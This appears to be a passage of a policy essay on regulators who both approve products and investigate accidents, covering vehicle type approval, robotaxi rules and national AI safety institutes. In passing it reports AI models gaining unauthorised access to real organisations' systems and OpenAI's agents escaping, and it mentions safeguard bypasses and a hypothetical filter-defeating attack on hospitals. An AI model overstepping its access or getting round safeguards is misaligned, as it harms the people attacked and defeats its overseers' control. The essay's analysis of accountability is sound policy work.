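European robotaxis mostly fall under vehicle law, and only a few articles of the AI Act apply to them. One of these articles, added in 2026, lets countries permit road tests under a plan agreed between the company and the national authority. The European Union requires "effective governance and accountability arrangements" for these tests, but not a separate investigator.

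Unlike the United States, the EU requires type approval for a new vehicle model. A national authority examines the design and test results, and its approval is normally valid throughout the EU. The manufacturer can choose which country's authority to ask, so an authority known for being difficult may lose business.

In September 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, had approved many of these cars and then had to decide what was wrong with them and whether Volkswagen's repairs were adequate.

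A dispute over Fiat followed in 2016, when German officials told the Commission that some Fiat diesels seemed to reduce their emissions controls after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test. Italy's transport ministry, which had approved the cars, defended them. In May 2017 the Commission began legal proceedings against Italy for failing to act. Italy was protecting a national carmaker as well as its own approval, so nobody can tell which motive mattered more. German officials were not neutral either, since attention to Fiat was convenient while Volkswagen was in trouble, but they had not approved the cars they found fault with.

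The EU responded with Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020. It requires each country's approval authority and market surveillance authority to keep their roles strictly separate and work independently of each other. The two may belong to the same organisation if they are managed autonomously in separate structures. Germany uses this option, so the KBA both approves cars and checks them afterwards, with separate teams under one president.

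The regulation's outside checks may therefore matter more. The Commission can test cars itself, assess how national authorities work, and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Countries must also carry out a minimum number of tests, one for every 40,000 vehicles newly registered in the previous year. For a country with 2.8 million new vehicles, that is

2,800,000 / 40,000 = 70 tests.

Repeat tests work well for checking exhaust emissions, as they did for factory pollution in the Gujarat audit trial, but they are less useful for driving software, which may fail only in rare situations. To approve a fully automated vehicle, an authority has to judge the manufacturer's whole argument that the vehicle is safe. The KBA also issues Germany's national permits for driverless vehicles, so after a robotaxi crash there, one part of the KBA might have to decide whether another part had judged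 the vehicle's safety badly. EU law requires independent safety investigators for aircraft, trains and ships, but not for cars.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

In 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The driver has to watch the road and remains responsible, so it is not an automated driving system, despite its name. In November 2025 Tesla had publicised the approval it expected and encouraged supporters to thank the RDW. The agency asked them to stop and said their messages would not affect its decision.

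Tesla relied partly on an EU procedure for approving new technology that existing rules do not allow for. Under this procedure, one country's authority can provisionally approve a vehicle for its own roads. Other countries may then accept that approval, and the Commission must authorise it before it becomes valid across the EU. Other governments can therefore examine the Dutch decision before anyone is hurt, and they have less reason to defend it than the RDW, which made it.

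If a Tesla using the system killed someone in the Netherlands, the RDW would have to consider whether to withdraw its own approval. But the country has an independent investigator, the Dutch Safety Board, which has examined a vehicle permission before. In 2018 a train hit a Stint, an electric wagon for carrying children, at a level crossing in Oss, killing four children. The transport ministry had admitted the Stint to public roads as a new kind of vehicle. The board concluded in 2019 that the ministry had let its wish to encourage innovation outweigh safety. The Stint had no AI, but the case resembles that of the delivery robots because the government had relaxed its usual procedures for a promising new vehicle.

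### Britain's no-blame inspectors

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary authorises vehicles that can safely drive themselves and also appoints inspectors to investigate incidents involving them. The inspectors can enter premises and demand evidence, but their investigations are for safety, not enforcement.

Parliament clearly considered blame but paid less attention to self-review. The inspectors who investigate self-driving cars may have to criticise a decision by the minister who appointed them. The transport department authorises these cars itself, with help from its own Vehicle Certification Agency, whereas Britain's aviation regulator is outside the department. The car inspectors will therefore be closer to the decisions they examine than aviation inspectors are.

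The transport secretary must also monitor how well authorised vehicles perform and report on this every year. The minister who authorised a vehicle will therefore write the report that could reveal it should not have been authorised.

The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. It decided to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme, so passengers could be riding before the inspectors are ready. In January 2026 it promised a Road Safety Investigation Branch to investigate road crashes in general. If the inspectors joined that branch, they would at least report to a chief who does not approve vehicles.

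### One ministry in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It gives the Ministry of Science and ICT the job of planning and supporting the AI industry, including data centres and start-ups. The same ministry investigates suspected violations, orders corrections and can impose fines of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and the science minister is expected to help.

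Companies generally do not need the ministry's permission to release an AI system, which limits how often the ministry would have to review its own decisions. But a company can ask the ministry to confirm whether its product counts as "high-impact", a category with extra safety duties. If the ministry wrongly said no and the product then hurt someone, the ministry's investigators would have to explain that the company took no extra precautions because the ministry's own letter said the product was not high-impact.

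The ministry also said it would not impose fines for at least the first year and would investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights. The delay in fines is not evidence of bias on its own, because many governments delay penalties under a new law so that companies can learn the rules. But a ministry mainly trying to grow the industry would have done the same.

### Comparing the laws

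The NTSB is in the table for comparison.

| Law or body | Who appoints and funds the investigator | Who publishes the findings | Can the investigator question the permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National governments | The authority publishes yearly sandbox reports or extracts, but the report on one trial needs the company's agreement | Possibly, but nothing obliges the authority to examine its own advice |
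| EU vehicle approval | National governments, with extra checks by the Commission | National authorities publish summaries of their checks | In part, by finding that an approved vehicle breaks the rules |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | The transport secretary, who also authorises the vehicles | The inspectors report to the transport secretary | Probably, since their task is to reduce risks whatever the source |
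| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The science ministry, from its own staff and budget | The act requires no public report on an accident's causes | Unlikely, because investigations concern violations by companies |
| NTSB | The president appoints members with the Senate's consent, and Congress funds the board | The board | Yes, and it has done so |

European legislators demanded "strict separation" for car authorities in 2018 but only impartiality for AI authorities in 2024. The difference may be justified, because most high-risk AI systems need no government approval before sale. The company or a private firm assesses them, so an AI authority usually has no permission to defend. The conflict arises mainly in sandboxes and supervised tests, which are temporary and fairly small. It could become much more common if governments began approving AI models before release.

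## What this means for national AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes are government bodies that study the most capable AI models. Most can't approve or block a model, so they have no permits to defend. But several test models before release, and missing a danger can embarrass an institute much as issuing a careless permit can embarrass a city.

### What each institute may do

The US institute opened in November 2023 under President Biden and has changed its name twice. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

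According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre tests models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. It is the industry's main contact in the government and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) put the spread and adoption of AI across the US economy at the top of the centre's focus areas. The centre's official tasks do not include approving models or investigating incidents.

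Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It also relies on voluntary access and has no regulatory powers. But it has more than three times the American centre's staff and apparently more influence within its own government, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Japan's institute is part of a technology agency under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, the same ministry that contained the nuclear regulator NISA before the Fukushima accident. The institute publishes guidance on evaluating AI systems and probing them for weaknesses.

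The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is different because it enforces the law. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and model access from developers of general-purpose models, order them to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Office.

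The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists investigating companies among the office's tasks, along with making the EU more competitive and helping its economy grow. The office has six units, including one for regulation and compliance, one for AI safety and one for innovation. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the 2026 amendments to the AI Act allow the office to inspect companies on site and to run its own sandbox. The office could therefore advise a start-up during a trial and later investigate it, as national authorities can.

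| Institute | Parent | Promotional mandate | Role before release | Power over incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISSI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Its own and the department's | Tests models by voluntary agreement | None, though it can reassess released models under the agreements |
| UK AI Security Institute | Science and technology ministry | The ministry's | Tests models by voluntary agreement | None |
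| Japan AI Safety Institute | Technology agency under the economy ministry | The ministry's | Publishes guidance on testing | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Its own and the Commission's | Supervises developers but doesn't approve models | Receives reports, investigates, orders corrections and fines |

### How a conflict arises without a permit

An institute that tested a model may later have to judge its own test. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under new terms, according to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI can test these companies' models before release and assess them again afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier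 AI National Security Testing*. If a released model proved dangerous, a second assessment could reveal that CAISI had missed something in the first.

How much an institute has to defend after an accident depends on what it claimed about the model's safety. In November 2024, the American and British institutes published results from a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about four weeks after the model was released. The American testers found that publicly known tricks got past its safeguards in most cases. Both institutes called their findings preliminary, and neither declared the model safe. This caution leaves them less to defend, but it also makes a test less useful to anyone deciding whether to release a model.

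Institutes also depend on developers for access. Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, which it could not get without their cooperation, so it has some reason to avoid offending them. The 2024 test suggests that an institute in this position can still publish unflattering results, since both institutes did so and Anthropic kept cooperating. But testers had found similar weaknesses in other companies' models, so the result did Anthropic little harm.

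CAISSI did not need Z.ai's permission to assess GLM-5.2, because the Chinese company had made the model's weights public. CAISSI also had no American company to protect, and publicising a Chinese model's faults could help it promote American AI. Readers therefore have reason to be more sceptical of its harsh reports on Chinese models and its mild reports on American ones.

A ministry's desire for economic growth could also influence the institute it oversees. In February 2025, Britain's science ministry announced its institute's new name and, on the same day, an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. The institute has continued to find faults in Anthropic's products. Transformer reported that Anthropic's safety document for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models lists several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American one.

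### When the department is harsh

A department that promotes an industry can still act against a company in it, as the US Commerce Department did with Anthropic in June 2026. According to Perez, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with filters that diverted risky requests to a weaker model. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. On 12 June the department barred foreign nationals from using either version, citing national security and a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both versions from everyone.

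The company objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. After training a new filter to block the bypass, it restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. If the bypass was already known, an investigator would want to know whether the government's testers knew about it before the release and, if so, whom they told.

CAISSI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the decision, which White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders had competed to influence. In April the White House had removed the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job, partly because the administration disliked the company. An institute under such pressure might be too harsh on companies the government dislikes, as well as too lenient on others.

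Later that June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models while the administration put a new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited unnamed sources. The centre had still not resumed publication in November. Keeping some results secret can be justified, because a detailed report on a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, but secrecy also hides any mistakes in the centre's tests.

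The centre is also losing its distance from the White House. In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office, two former officials said in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Supporters say this could bring the centre more money and attention. But White House officials influence which models companies release, so the centre's staff would have trouble criticising a release that their superiors had favoured.

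### An attack with a tested model

In a hypothetical case set in 2027, an American company lets CAISI and the British institute test its next model. Both find that it can break into well-defended computer networks if someone removes its safeguards. The company adds a filter, which the institutes try for two weeks to get past and fail. The company then releases the model. Four months later, a criminal gang finds a prompt that defeats the filter and uses the model to shut down a group of hospitals. Several patients die, and the damage comes to $300 million.

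The company has the logs, so it would examine the model first. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The search was useful, but nobody outside Anthropic had the power to order it. In the hospital case, CAISSI could test the model again if the company cooperated. The EU's AI Office could demand access if the company offered the model in Europe, and the police would look for the gang.

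**The company's conduct.** The EU's AI Office could check whether the company had properly assessed the risk of cyberattacks. In the United States, state law matters more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report or breaks its own published safety rules. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require developers to report within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

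None of these state offices tested the model or has the job of promoting AI companies, so they should be fairly impartial. But the hospital attack might not be reported to them. Under California's law, companies generally have to report harm from an outside attack only if it involves a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. New York's definitions are similar. Even after a larger attack, the laws require the company to report it but don't require the state to find out why the safeguards failed. Perez notes that state AI laws also don't give officials the power to stop a system.

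In practice, people might take a warning to whichever official they know. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that when Amazon had concerns about safety at Anthropic in 2026, it contacted the treasury secretary, who doesn't oversee AI testing.

Nobody would have the specific job of examining the institutes' test. In the United States, the GAO, the Commerce Department's inspector general or a congressional committee could choose to examine it, and in Britain a parliamentary committee or the National Audit Office could. These bodies are independent of the testers but would need to borrow technical experts.

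They would also have to distinguish a careless test from an unlucky one. Suppose that one in every 10,000 attempts to get past the filter succeeds, and the institutes made 2,000 attempts. Their chance of finding at least one that worked was only

P(at least one success in 2,000) = 1 − 0.9999^2,000 ≈ 18%.

Criminals around the world who made 100,000 attempts in four months would almost certainly succeed. The testers could have worked competently and still found nothing. Or they might have ignored an obvious method, or run out of time and told the company that the filter was sound. An outsider could tell which of these happened only from the records of what the testers tried and what they told the company.

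### Proposals that would give institutes more to defend

*Certified Safe*, a 2024 plan for regulating the most capable models, borrows from the way the FAA certifies aircraft. In *Certified Safe* (2024), the process runs as follows:

1. A company that plans to use more than a set amount of computing power must get the regulator's authorisation before it starts training.
2. During training, the regulator sets requirements for release, and the company plans an experiment to meet each one.
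3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for its legal use and for safety measures after release.

This would give the public much stronger protection than a voluntary test, because the company couldn't release a model that failed. But the regulator would also have approved every experiment, so after the attack on the hospitals it would have to ask whether it had required the wrong ones. *Certified Safe* cites the safety of American commercial aviation as evidence for the FAA's method, but the NTSB's investigations contributed to that record too. A government that copied only the certification would leave out these separate investigations, which keep the regulator from being the only one to review its own decisions.

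In Executive Order 14,409, signed in June 2026, President Trump declined for now to authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models. But that same month OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, and released it in July. Transformer described the government as delaying and "then approving" the model. If officials do approve models informally, they may later want to defend those decisions, but investigators will have no permit to read. The administration finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

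Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI to another department, such as Energy, because the Commerce Department's mission of economic growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national security expertise, but the move might replace one conflict of interest with another. The department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and a critical report on one of them could disrupt that project.

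According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act would have had the AI Office assess some systems before they went on sale. The office would then have been enforcing the law against systems it had assessed itself. A separate assessor would avoid this conflict, but the Commission proposed the AI Office because these systems are complex and companies sell them in many countries at once.

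Capability limits could create the same problem. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies slow their progress, with evaluators working inside them and coordinated checkpoints for what their models can do. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. Someone would have to certify whether a model had reached a checkpoint, most obviously the institutes or private evaluators. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that outside evaluators can now warn a company but not stop it. If a certificate decided whether a company could continue, the certifier would have far more power and a much stronger reason to defend its decisions.

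A certificate that a model's abilities are below a limit is especially likely to be wrong. Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting the model to demonstrate it, but if they fail, they may not have found the right method. The certifier would therefore need someone else to check its negative findings after an incident, particularly if a competitor or a criminal had later got the model to do what the testers could not.

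### Ways to separate testing from investigation

An institute could create an incident team whose members had not tested the model in question. Britain's institute could probably afford one, but it would be harder for CAISSI, which receives $10 million a year, about 7% of what the NTSB spent in 2025. If each investigator cost $250,000 a year, a team of eight would take a fifth of CAISSI's budget. The incident team and the testing team would also have the same head, who could decide that the hospital inquiry need not cover the test.

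Keeping records would cost much less. Before a release, testers could write down which version they tested, what they tried, how long they had, and what they told the company. The company could keep a copy of that version, and auditors with security clearance could read the secret parts of the records later. This would not require a second set of experts until something went wrong. If an outside body such as the GAO already held a copy of the records, testers couldn't easily rewrite their reasons after an attack. The weakness of this approach is that the records might go unread.

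The American and British institutes have an agreement to share research and testing, so either could investigate models the other had tested. Its investigators would already understand the methods and would answer to a different government. But an institute that took part in a joint test can't review it independently. For the hospital case, the two institutes would have to ask a third country or agree in advance that only one of them tests each model. A foreign investigator may also have national interests to protect, as the dispute over the Ethiopian 737 MAX crash showed. The United States might also refuse to share classified results.

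An outside investigator would go further. On 21 September 2026, a panel set up by the UN General Assembly gave a limited example by publishing a brief on the escape of OpenAI's agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An inquiry into the hospital attack would also need that kind of detail about the institutes, including who saw warning signs and what they did about them. A scientific panel can't compel a company or a government to provide it, so a permanent investigator would need legal powers like the NTSB's.

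### Private verifiers

Several American lawmakers would rather have government-licensed private organisations check AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would audit how the developers manage risk and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certification would give a company some help in court. A California bill that would have protected certified companies against lawsuits failed this year.

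AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the main objection. Developers would typically choose and pay the verifier, which would have a reason to be lenient to keep the customer. Pollution auditors in Gujarat had the same incentive before the trial there. Supporters answer that private experts understand the technology better than an agency does, and that competition will keep their standards up to date. Competition would do this only if customers wanted strict verifiers, and a company in a hurry to release a model may prefer a lenient one.

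Gujarat's remedy of random assignment and a common fund could work for AI too. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a similar plan, in which an independent body would accredit and fund evaluators. AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudged a model would lose its own money. That should make the insurer careful before release. After the hospital attack, however, the insurer might want to find that the company had broken the terms of its policy, to avoid paying.

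Using private verifiers also doesn't stop the government from reviewing its own decisions. In an earlier draft of the federal bill, CAISSI would have licensed and overseen the verifiers. If a verifier approved the filter that the gang defeated, the centre would have to ask whether it should have licensed that verifier. Its stake would be smaller than if it had done the test itself, because it would have made no judgment about the model.

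### Whether governments can afford to split the work

A defender of combined institutes can reply that there are too few experts to staff two bodies. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a 2024 comparison of auditing in nine high-risk industries by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, supports this. It estimates that a large jurisdiction like the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests and leave some other audits to private firms under public oversight. The EU's AI Office has more than 125 staff for all its work, including promoting AI. A study described in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* found its planned staffing too small for enforcement and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

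The scarcity of experts is a good argument against duplicating a whole institute, but a weaker one against appointing a small outside team. Investigating a test takes much less work than running a testing programme if serious incidents are rare, and investigators can borrow specialists for a few months.

Defenders also warn that companies may stop sharing models voluntarily if the testers also investigate them. A company already takes a risk when it gives CAISI a version without safeguards, and the risk would grow if the centre could use the results to punish it. This is a serious concern in the United States and Britain, though less so in the EU, where the AI Office can now demand access. But it is a reason to separate the roles, since companies would have less to fear from testers who never took part in investigations. The law could also limit how investigators used the testers' records,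 as it does with evidence in air-accident inquiries.

Companies' behaviour in 2026 gives some idea of how likely they are to withdraw. Three months after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its models offline, Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. Harsh treatment by the government had evidently not made them refuse all scrutiny. But those evaluators can't penalise anyone, so the companies may still be less open with testers who also investigate.
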